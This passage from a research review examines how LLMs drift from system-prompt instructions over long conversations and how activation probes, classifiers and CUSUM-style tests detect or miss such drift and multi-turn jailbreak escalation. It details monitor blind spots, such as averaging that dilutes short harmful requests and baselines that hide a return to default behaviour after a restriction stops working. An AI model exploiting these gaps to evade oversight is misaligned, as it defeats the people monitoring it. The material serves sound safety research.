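In the deeper layers of trained small Pythia models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7. With α = 0.6, the difference at token 1,000 is a quarter of its size at token 100, but adding 50 tokens at token 500 reduces the remaining difference by only 6%. A comparison with the previous turn would easily miss such a gradual internal change. However, the curve is an average over many prompts and texts, and the measurements stop at about 2,000 tokens.

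When Xiang adjusted the attention scores to make up for the prompt's shrinking share, the fading stopped or reversed. This is good evidence that less attention weakens the prompt's trace in the activations. But the attention weights alone were misleading about the size of that trace, because trained models often give a lot of attention to the first token, which carries little information. The prompt's share of attention can therefore change without a matching change in what reaches the later activations.

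The link between this fading and drift in behaviour is weaker. In multi-turn conversations, boosting attention to the prompt more as the text grew longer tended to make the model follow its instructions better. But a constant boost with the same average strength did just as well. If the growing loss of attention were the main problem, the growing boost should have worked better.

A fading trace also needn't change what the model does, because its earlier replies can keep it following the instruction. A model told to answer in French soon has many French replies in its context, and these would be a good reason to continue in French even if the original prompt had no remaining effect. Xiang's main experiment removes this influence by using later text written independently of the prompts. That is necessary for measuring the prompt's own trace, but it makes the loss look more serious than it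 would be in many real conversations.

Larger and more recent models still drift from their instructions. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played students with ADHD talking to a friend about school. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages (14 turns). Four models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

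Repeating the full description of the student slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The best method slowed the decline by 87% but, like the others, did not stop it. In that method, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a short correction.

These results are compatible with fading attention, but Leins and colleagues didn't measure attention. If the model had only stopped attending to the description, repeating the whole text should have worked at least as well as a few sentences of correction. But the corrections also contained information about what had changed, so the comparison isn't entirely even. Each reminder lasted for only one reply, so the study can't show what a permanent one would do. And since the raters scored only the latest four messages, the scores could have fallen partly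 because the conversation moved on to subjects where the symptoms were less obvious.

An agent that seems to forget its goal may instead be interpreting ambiguous instructions differently as the situation changes. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in simulations with and without a statement in the system prompt that they had to use their entire budget, including the stocks they already held. GPT-5 mini strayed from its goal under the vaguer prompt but consistently followed the clearer one. Most other models did about the same or slightly better with the clearer prompt.

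### How strong the causal evidence is

Earlier text can affect an answer only through the model's activations, but the change in activations that researchers have measured may not be the one that changed the answer.

The evidence that text changes answers is strong. Lin and colleagues edited the replies while keeping the rest of the conversation fixed, and the mistake they planted had a very large effect. However, they measured probabilities and answers, not activations. They also measured attention to the user's information and to the model's earlier commitments, but they call that measure descriptive rather than causal.

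There is moderate evidence that internal changes can alter a model's answers while the text stays the same. Raising attention to the system prompt made models follow it better, and activation capping made replies safer in the few long conversations where Lu and colleagues tried it. But researchers chose the size of these changes, so the results don't show that the conversation itself had changed the model's internals that much, or that such a change had caused the original shift in behaviour.

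The most important link for this question, from slow movement along a measured direction to a changed answer, has the weakest evidence. Geng and colleagues tracked answers and actions but did not look inside the models. Xiang tracked a slow internal change, but the instruction-following experiments tested the effect of adding attention and did not measure how much of the drift the internal change had caused.

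A more direct test would keep the text of a long conversation unchanged and reset one projection to its value on turn 1. In the earlier 40-turn example, the log-odds of the new answer rise from −4 to 4. If resetting the projection at turn 40 lowered them to 2, that direction would account for a quarter of the rise, and the probability of the new answer would fall only from 98% to 88%. Researchers would also have to make equally large changes in random directions as a control, because any large edit to the activations can disrupt an answer.

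## Whether drift grows, levels off or reverses

Small steps produce a large change only if they keep going in the same direction. A model could instead settle at a modest distance from where it started, or go back to its usual behaviour after an unusual prompt.

### The equilibrium model

The common view is that drift keeps accumulating as a conversation gets longer. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. They measured drift with the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Lin and colleagues used, but to compare two models that read the same conversation. Dₜ is the divergence of the tested model's next-token predictions at turn t from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which also has the original goal. Dongre and colleagues describe its change from one turn to the next as:

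Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The term g is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a correction, such as reminding the model of its goal. If g is positive when the divergence is low and negative when it is high, the divergence moves towards an equilibrium, a level where it stops changing on average.

To estimate it, the researchers fitted a straight line, a + bDₜ, to the change between turns. If b is negative, the line reaches zero at:

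D* = −a/b

For example, if a = 6 and b = −0.5, the equilibrium is 12. A divergence of 4 grows by 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 to reach 8, then rises to 10 and 11 over the next two turns. A divergence of 20 falls to 16, 14 and 13. Each turn halves the distance to 12. A correction that subtracts 1 per turn lowers a to 5 and the equilibrium to 10.

In one experiment, models spent eight turns rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pressed for a chattier style. In another, they played customers with fixed goals, such as booking a flight. Divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing over the 8 to 10 turns tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated equilibrium divergence fell from 20.4 without reminders to 17.6 with them.

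The customer experiment gives more direct evidence that reminders help. Two reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. Another model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

### What a negative slope can't show

Noise alone would produce a negative slope, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force. If the divergence varied independently from turn to turn around 15, with nothing pulling it back, a turn at 19 would usually be followed by a lower one because 19 is unusually high.

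If Dₜ = 15 + eₜ, where e is independent noise with variance σ², the size of this effect follows from regressing the change Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ on Dₜ. The change equals eₜ₊₁ − eₜ, so its covariance with Dₜ is −σ² and the slope is −σ²/σ² = −1. The change has variance 2σ², and the regression line explains half of it.

This problem also occurs in other sciences. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) calls it mathematical coupling and gives the example of comparing a bird's initial body mass with the mass it loses while incubating eggs, where the initial mass is part of both quantities. When the two measurements are unrelated and equally variable, a formula in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives a correlation of −0.71 between starting value and change, which is again one half when squared.

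The published fits are close to what noise would produce:

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Share of variance explained | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise (theory) | none | −1 | 0.50 | its average |
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
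| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is also the reference model, so its row should contain almost no drift to correct, yet its slope is nearly the same as Llama 70B's. The paper describes a consistent downward shift with reminders, but Llama 70B's estimated equilibrium went up.

The fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is also less reliable than it appears. With a slope of −2.44, a divergence 1 above the equilibrium would be 1.44 below it on the next turn and about 2.1 above it on the turn after that. Under this fit, the swings would grow every turn, so 17.6 wouldn't be a stable level. The slope is more likely a result of too little data. Eight turns provide only seven changes, and every rank correlation in the paper is a value possible with seven data points.

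With so few turns, even a random walk, which has no restoring force and can wander without limit, also tends to give a negative slope, because any step from the sample's highest value must be downwards. A better test would be to push a model away from its usual level with one planted exchange, then see whether it returns over several turns without a reminder.

### What a steady average can hide

Even without the regression, the raw measurements still show that divergence didn't grow uncontrollably in these experiments. But they reveal little about whether a particular answer changed.

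One reason is that GPT-4.1, the reference model, reads the same conversation as the tested model. If the conversation moves both models in the same direction, the divergence between them can stay level while both change. The two models also differ before the conversation starts, so part of the divergence is unrelated to drift.

Averaging can also hide a change on a single topic. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions and the tested model initially agrees with the reference on all of them. On one question, its probability of "Yes" then rises from 2% to 98%, while the reference stays at 2%. The divergence on that question becomes 0.96 × log 49, or about 3.7, but the average over all the questions rises by only 0.037. The unexplained variation in the Llama fits had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 5.3, so such a small increase would be invisible. Gemma's answers changed similarly after the chakras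 conversation.

Ten turns is also short. In the earlier 40-turn example, the probability of the new answer is only 12% after ten turns, so someone who stopped there might conclude that the model was stable.

*AMEL* (2026) supports levelling off over a longer range. It had models judge items after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, 90% of which had the same verdict. The bias from the earlier verdicts didn't grow with their number, which the author considers consistent with an equilibrium. Most of the bias must therefore have appeared within the first five judgments. The experiment fixed the proportion of each verdict in advance, so a biased judgment couldn't add to the history and make the next one more biased.

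*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) takes the opposite view, that drift can slow down but can't reverse unless someone clears the context. It argues that text from before a user's correction stays in the context and keeps influencing the model. But later text can outweigh it. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, a single added exchange moved Gemma's factuality reading much of the way back. The argument better explains why corrections are often incomplete than why drift couldn't reverse. When Zhang and colleagues restated the exact requirements, for example, the scores only partly recovered.

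### Conversations between copies of a model

A model's behaviour can also settle a long way from where it started. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported connecting two copies of the model with very open instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". The copies nearly always began discussing consciousness, then thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or messages representing silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points.

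Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that tiny biases accumulate when copies of Claude reply to each other. If Claude leans slightly towards spiritual topics, each copy answers a message that already leans that way and adds a little more. In the equation above, b would be positive. If every reply went 10% further than the one before, the effect would be about 17 times as large after 30 replies, although no reply would stand out from the previous one. This account of gradual drift is plausible, but Anthropic's transcripts don't establish it, because a few sudden changes of subject could produce the same progression.

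Conversations between copies are also unusual, since neither side has a task or a reason to change the subject. When Claude could end these conversations, it did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. But Anthropic found that Claude also reached that stage within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful.

Newer Claude models seem to settle on other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests, reports that the most common topic was the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50% of conversations) and performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%).

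Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such states in several companies' models. Two models debated each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one arguing for a position and the other against it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. The researchers turned each reply into a text embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic.

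Ko and Geiping computed these embeddings from the models' output and didn't read any activations, so the trajectories show changes in the models' writing, not in their internal states.

Debates between copies of the same model started in similar places and ended in regions typical of that model. To measure how distinct each region was, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance from a model's final replies to those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the spread of the model's own final replies. They treat any score above 1 as separation, and the scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

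That threshold is too low, because the formula always gives at least 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the first group's spread plus the second group's average squared distance from the first group's centre. Two models with the same distribution of final replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less. When the researchers grouped replies by model, a different measure of clustering, which runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.066. This was more than chance would produce, but it indicates broad, overlapping regions in the two-dimensional map they used.

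It is also unclear whether the conversations had settled. For three models, each model's final replies on different topics were closer together than its first replies, but for the other five they were further apart. The debates were still moving away from their original topics at turn 20. The best evidence for typical regions is that similar ones appeared when Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with new random seeds, and when they replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones.

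Where a model ends up in a conversation depends partly on which model it is talking to. When two different models debated, each usually moved towards the region where the other ended up when talking to itself. Ko and Geiping measured this movement on a scale from 0 (no movement towards the partner's usual endpoint) to 1 (the full distance in that direction). It averaged 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku, so partners influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku's partners also began commenting more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does.

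The embeddings of Grok's replies as supporter and as opponent became similar, but the positions it reported in the two roles stayed far apart. A monitor that uses only embeddings could therefore wrongly classify a shared writing style as agreement.

### Back to the default style

A model given an unusual prompt often drifts towards its normal behaviour. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) told DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to be either sarcastic or cold. They ran the same 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, on every model with each style prompt and without one, which produced 90,000 replies. DeepSeek-V3 then rated every reply, including its own, from 1 to 7 on qualities such as inappropriateness and empathy.

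The researchers compared each styled reply with the same model's reply to the same script without the style prompt. The table gives the average difference in the ratings relevant to each style, early and late in the conversation:

| Model | Sarcastic, early → late | Cold, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

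All three models became warmer under the cold prompt. DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini lost most of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of its sarcasm. Models therefore often return to their default style, but this depends on the model and the style they are prompted to use.

The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the user couldn't have caused the change by reacting to the sarcasm. But the researchers used a sliding window, which drops older text from long conversations. This may have contributed to the change by removing early sarcastic replies that would have encouraged more sarcasm.

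The examples given to the rating model may also have skewed its ratings. For each reply, it received three human-rated examples, chosen partly by whether the reply came early, in the middle or late in the conversation. If the late examples were milder, they could have lowered the late ratings even for equally sarcastic replies. This can't explain the whole result, because Gemini's sarcasm ratings hardly fell under the same procedure.

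The fastest fitted decline was 3.0 points over 100 turns, or 0.03 per turn. The rating model typically differed from the human average by 0.6 to 0.8 points on the qualities used to measure sarcasm. Comparing two consecutive replies therefore could not reliably detect a 0.03-point drop, though the total change is obvious.

Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, found a similar return in activations. They trained probes to read human values and tracked the difference between opposing pairs, such as universalism and power, in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Without instructions, all three models favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security. When a system prompt and the user both pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards power, the reading moved that way for three or four turns but was back on the universalism side by turn 7. The system prompt hardly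 affected the replies' fluency and relevance, so checking their quality wouldn't have revealed the change.

The speed of drift varied a lot between models. In conversations where the system prompt favoured self-direction and the user favoured security, Qwen 3 14B's average reading fell from 2.10 on turn 1 to 0.4 or less on turn 2 and stayed there. Llama 3.1 70B's declined steadily from 1.13 to 0.40, about 0.08 per turn. Llama 8B's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Part of Qwen's sudden drop may come from the setup, because the researchers wrote the first user message and the simulated user began pushing only after it.

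Liscio and colleagues trained the probes on separate pieces of text, so the readings could also have changed because the directions came to mean something else during the conversation. But if the readings are roughly right, the fading was sometimes slow and sometimes sudden under the same kind of pressure.

Models can also move towards the default without a style prompt. Lu and colleagues found that in some writing conversations, the model started further from the assistant character and then moved back towards it.

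### Which pattern a monitor would miss

Suppose a style score is 0 for a model's default behaviour and 3 for a style set by a prompt. The three patterns might then look like this over 100 turns:

| Pattern | Score at start | Score at end | Distance from start | Distance from default at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off early | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moves to a new stable state | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
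| Returns to default | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A step monitor will have trouble detecting any of these changes if they are gradual, since even a total change of 3 is only about 0.03 per turn. A level monitor that uses the start of the conversation as its reference can detect both of the large changes. But if its reference is the model's ordinary behaviour, on which developers have the most data, it would show the return to default as a steady improvement.

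The return to default behaviour is therefore the hardest pattern to detect. It may be harmless, or even welcome if the prompted style was abusive. It is more serious if the prompt contained a restriction that the model doesn't follow by default, such as an instruction never to suggest doses of medicine. The monitor would then be least likely to raise an alarm when the restriction had stopped working.

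Using the start of the conversation as the reference solves this only if the prompt is still working while the monitor collects that data. Qwen's reading had already fallen by turn 2, so nine turns of a ten-turn reference period would come after the drop.

A new stable state is easier to detect with a fixed reference. If a monitor's baseline moves with the conversation, it will eventually match the new state, and the monitor will no longer detect a difference. Once the model has settled, there are also no further shifts to detect.

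Levelling off is the least worrying pattern if the model's internal state has levelled off too, but we can't tell that from the output alone. In the 40-turn example, the log-odds of the new answer reach 4, a probability of 98%. If they rose to 8, the probability would increase only to 99.97%, so the answers would seem to have stopped changing. But it would then take twice as much opposing evidence to bring the old answer back to an even chance.

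## Monitors that read the model's activations

A model's activations can keep changing while its answers stay the same, so a monitor that reads activations might detect drift before it shows in the text. Such a monitor also needs little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations. Whether it can detect a slow change depends on how it combines its readings over the conversation.

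### From a probe to an alarm

Google uses probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) run prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model and train a probe on the activations from a layer about halfway up. The probe then scores each new prompt, and a score above a threshold triggers a safeguard.

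A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest total error on a separate set of prompts, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

A probe can also run while the model is writing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system at Anthropic that computes a score at every token:

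zₜ = w · hₜ + b

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and training sets w and b. One odd token could push this score over the threshold, so the system smooths it with a moving average:

mₜ = α zₜ + (1 − α) mₜ₋₁

If α is 0.5, as in a version that Kramár and colleagues tested, everything ten or more tokens back has a combined weight of less than 0.1%. This doesn't make slow drift harder to detect, because each activation already depends on the whole context. The full Anthropic system uses the probe to select suspicious exchanges for a second stage that uses more compute. In a trial, the system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

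Smoothing matters because raw readings are noisy. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), a probe read one token at a time as a model wrote out its reasoning. Its reading changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next and swung between extremes. Readings that pooled all the tokens so far were stable enough to follow over time, but pooling can make a monitor slow to respond.

Suppose a probe's score starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 every turn without noise, and the monitor alarms at 4:

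| What the monitor compares with 4 | Value after 50 turns | Alarm after |
|---|---|---|
| Latest score | 5 | 40 turns |
| Highest score so far | 5 | 40 turns |
| Average score over the conversation | 2.5 | 80 turns |
| Change since the previous turn | 0.1 | never |
| Sum of all changes since the start | 5 | 40 turns |

A monitor that checks the latest score detects this change as easily as a sudden jump to 5 because, like activation capping, it depends only on the current position.

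### NeuroFilter and activation velocity

*NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) presents a monitor for conversations that turn harmful gradually. In its main example, an AI agent with access to a patient's records talks to an insurance agent. The AI agent is allowed to discuss the patient's latest hospital visit, but not the rest of their medical history. The monitor is meant to detect users seeking information they shouldn't have.

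Let aₜ be the activation at the end of the user's message on turn t. Das and Fioretto define the activation velocity as the difference between successive turns:

vₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

They train a linear probe on these differences, which gives a direction w that separates attacks from harmless conversations. The monitor then adds up the projections and alarms if the total passes a threshold:

Cₜ = w · v₁ + w · v₂ + … + w · vₜ

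If NeuroFilter judged each velocity separately, it would be a step monitor and would miss a slow drift. It doesn't, because it uses the sum. Every activation between the first and the last appears in that sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

Cₜ = w · (aₜ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the activation at the start of the conversation. NeuroFilter is a level monitor, despite the word "velocity", and uses a₀ as its reference.

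Cₜ isn't a cumulative monitor either, because it adds up changes in the activation's position along w rather than the position itself. If the activation moves by 1 along w on turn 2 and stays there, Cₜ stays at 1. A monitor that added up the position would gain 1 on every later turn, so even a small lasting shift would eventually set it off. CUSUM, a standard statistical test, works in a similar way.

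The cancellation also explains a result in the paper's appendix. Das and Fioretto trained a second probe on the total displacement, aₜ − a₀, instead of on the velocities. The two probes performed about equally well. NeuroFilter raised one false alarm, and the second probe missed two attacks. Both probes measure displacement from the start when in use, so they can differ only in the direction they learned and the threshold.

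The researchers generated 80 conversations of 20 turns each for the insurance test and used half for training. On the other half, the monitor for Qwen 2.5 32B missed no attacks. Across the three main models, the monitor caught every attack within three turns. Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier, missed 65% of the attacks and flagged every harmless conversation.

The reported false-alarm rate of 0.05% can't be correct, because the test half contains 40 conversations, or 800 turns, and a single false alarm on one turn would be 0.125%. The figure is probably the fraction 0.05, which would mean that one in 20 harmless conversations raised a false alarm. The perfect detection rate is also uncertain because the test is so small. If it included 20 attacks, catching all of them is compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 14%.

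A harder test used 900 conversations, half of them attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Catching attacks within three turns is a good result for a privacy filter, but it means these attacks differed from harmless conversations almost from the start. The test doesn't show what would happen if the activation took 50 turns to move the same distance. The formula suggests that NeuroFilter would still raise an alarm, unless activations in ordinary conversations move just as far. Activations move as a text grows, so a threshold that works over 20 turns might cause many false alarms over 100.

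The choice of threshold makes this more serious. A threshold picked on the training data took up to seven turns to catch simulated attackers with other styles. A threshold of 0 worked better, and Das and Fioretto consider it more generally usable, but it sets off the alarm at any net movement along w. That works in the insurance test because the harmless conversations mostly moved the other way. If an ordinary chat moved randomly along w, it would be above 0 about half the time.

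NeuroFilter is also limited to the kind of change its developers trained it on. The privacy direction for the insurance task was almost at right angles to the one for a scheduling task, and a probe for general harmfulness never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance prompts. Das and Fioretto list subtle, long-term strategies among the method's limitations.

### Short passages in very long inputs

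Prompt length itself can also make a probe fail. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on harmful requests placed among huge amounts of code. The harmless long prompts in the same test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 99% of the harmful requests, because a long context can outweigh a short request in the average. For example, if a 100-token request scores 5 per token and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is about −0.999.

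An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, still missed 88%. Its score is a weighted average:

score = Σ e^(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and sⱼ determines its weight. Even if each of the 100 harmful tokens had 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they would have less than 2% of the total.

The designs that fixed this use a maximum instead of an overall average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, also arrived at a probe based on maximums. The table gives the results for long prompts and for multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity:

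| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, overall average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |

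Training the attention probe on long prompts gave the fewest misses on them, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The saved activations no longer fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

Using the maximum score also has a weakness, because a longer text creates more chances for error. One probe based on maximums flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of long ones. A monitor that keeps the highest score in a conversation would have the same problem as the conversation grows, so its threshold has to suit the longest conversations it will be used on.

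These fixes help monitors find a short harmful passage in a long harmless text. In a slow drift, there may be no passage that stands out. The ten-token window could still detect the drift, but only if the activations eventually move far enough to raise one window's score above the threshold.

The multi-turn results are closer to the case of slow change, because those attacks start out harmless and escalate. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of them. Its training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. The false-alarm rates are rough because, judging by the percentages, they seem to come from only 61 harmless chats.

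Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on inputs, not on replies in progress. They show that an attention probe could run during a reply with little compute by keeping running totals of the two sums in its formula. But those totals grow with the text, so each new token tends to count for less, and a change late in the text would take longer to affect the score.

### How much of the conversation to read

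A detector can read only the latest message or the whole conversation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) compares these options for a detector that uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient describes how small changes to a model's weights would alter the probability of a given reply. The detector computes the gradient for a short reply agreeing to the user's request, without changing any weights, and compares it with the average gradient for known unsafe requests.

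The researchers measured how often the detector gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Given three user messages at a time, the detector scored 0.98 when the harmless conversations were written by a language model, but only 0.76 when they were real. A threshold chosen using the model-written conversations flagged 8.7% of them as attacks, and 90.9% of the real ones. The model-written conversations were also shorter, which may explain part of the gap.

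Against the real conversations, the best amount of history depended on the model:

| What the detector reads | Llama 3.1 8B, attacks written by people | Llama 3.1 8B, automated escalation | Qwen 2.5 7B, attacks written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user message alone | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three user messages at a time | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All user messages together | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

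For Llama, more history made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the gradient away from the unsafe reference. But for Qwen, the full history worked best by a small margin, so dilution doesn't worsen detection in every model.

The results for automated escalation attacks are the most worrying for detecting gradual change. The detector did no better than guessing on single messages, and with more history it usually scored the attacks as safer than ordinary chats. But the attacks averaged only about three user messages, so they were hardly slow. The detector also reads only the user's messages, while behavioural drift happens in the model's replies.

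More history helped a different detector. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), scoring all the user's messages so far, instead of only the latest one, cut false alarms on harmless conversations from 51.2% to 22.0% and missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%. How a detector combines messages therefore seems to matter more than how many it reads.

A detector that reads only text supports this. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a network to classify whole conversations, including the assistant's replies. One part of the network turns each message into a summary vector, and another compares these vectors in order and can also use individual words from the messages.

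Hu and colleagues tested their network on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were attacks. It caught 92.1% of the attacks, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were attacks. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.9394. It also flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same task, it caught 78.3% of the attacks and flagged 5.8% of the safe conversations. The network caught only 75.6% of the attacks when they replaced its second part with a plain average of the summaries.

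Attacks made up 42% of the test conversations. If one in a thousand conversations were an attack, the same detector would raise about 30 false alarms for each attack it caught.

The "whole conversation" is also limited to the latest 24 messages, which is 12 turns if each turn is a user message and a reply. In the earlier 40-turn example, the new answer already has a probability of 83% when the last 12 turns begin. The detector would have no record of the old answer to compare it with, so it could flag the conversation only if the recent text looked harmful in itself.

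### Attacks and unprompted drift

The harmful examples in all these multi-turn tests are deliberate attacks. But Lu and colleagues found that models moved away from the assistant character in therapy-like and philosophical conversations where nobody attempted a jailbreak. These studies did not test NeuroFilter, the Gemini probes or the gradient detector on that kind of drift, and there are reasons to doubt that their results would carry over to it.

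These detectors look for a user's harmful request or intent. A distressed user who becomes attached to a chatbot may have no such intent, so the reading could stay normal while the replies get worse. Researchers can also use an attack's known goal to label their training data. Unprompted drift may have no clear endpoint and may partly reverse, so it's hard to say which turns a detector should have flagged. None of these tests measured the false-alarm rate separately for ordinary conversations of 50 or 100 turns.

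Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, come closer to monitoring ordinary conversations. They found directions for six traits in Llama 3.1 8B, including sycophancy, empathy and toxicity. After each user message, and before the reply, their interface computes a score for each trait:

s = a · v / ‖v‖²

Here, a is the activation at the end of the user's message, and v is the difference between the average activations for replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite. A rise of 1 in the score is therefore a movement as large as that difference. The interface plots the scores over the conversation, so a user can notice a slow rise even if no single turn stands out.

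In an experiment with 246 people, those who saw the changing scores judged the chatbot's behaviour more accurately than those who saw a fixed display or none. The scores also closely matched the strength of each trait specified in a system prompt. But those traits were set by the prompt rather than by a long conversation, and what a direction in the activations represents can change as a conversation goes on. The interface also has no alarm threshold and users must interpret the scores themselves, so the study gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for drift.

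## Statistical tests that add up weak signals over turns

Users of Karny and colleagues' interface have to judge whether a slow rise matters. A statistical test can flag such a rise with a known false-alarm rate. The standard test for small, lasting changes is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control.

### How CUSUM works

Suppose a monitor takes one reading per turn, such as a projection. CUSUM first standardises the reading xₜ, using the average μ and standard deviation σ of normal readings:

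zₜ = (xₜ − μ) / σ

It then subtracts a small allowance k, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from G₀ = 0

The monitor alarms when G exceeds a threshold h. Here are six turns with μ = 10, σ = 2 and k = 0.25:

| Turn | Reading | Standardised | After subtracting k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
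| 2 | 9.0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0 (reset) |
| 3 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 1.15 | 2.20 |

None of these readings is unusual, but several in a row are a little high, and the total reflects that.

After 100 normal turns, a plain sum of the readings would have a standard deviation of 10, so it would often pass a threshold of 8 by chance. Subtracting the allowance of 0.25 each turn makes this less likely because it pulls the total down unless the readings really have risen. The reset keeps a long normal stretch from hiding a later change. Without it, the total would average −25 after 100 normal turns, and a shift of half a standard deviation would take another 100 turns to bring it back to zero.

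This version detects only rises. A monitor can also detect falls by running a second total on −zₜ, but this roughly halves the time between false alarms.

### A shift of half a standard deviation

The detection delay is the number of turns between a change and the alarm. Comparing delays fairly requires monitors with the same false-alarm rate. The simplest alternative to CUSUM raises an alarm whenever a single reading is more than 3 standard deviations above normal. If the noise is independent from turn to turn and follows a normal distribution, it raises a false alarm about once in 740 turns. According to tables published by the software company SAS, a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 does so about as often.

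| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average turns to an alarm, single reading above 3 | Average turns to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 741 | 737 |
| 0.25 | 336 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

CUSUM detects a shift of half a standard deviation in 29 turns, compared with about 160 for the single-reading alarm. Few conversations last 160 turns, so the single-reading alarm would usually miss the change. The single-reading alarm is faster only for large shifts. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that people often run both for this reason.

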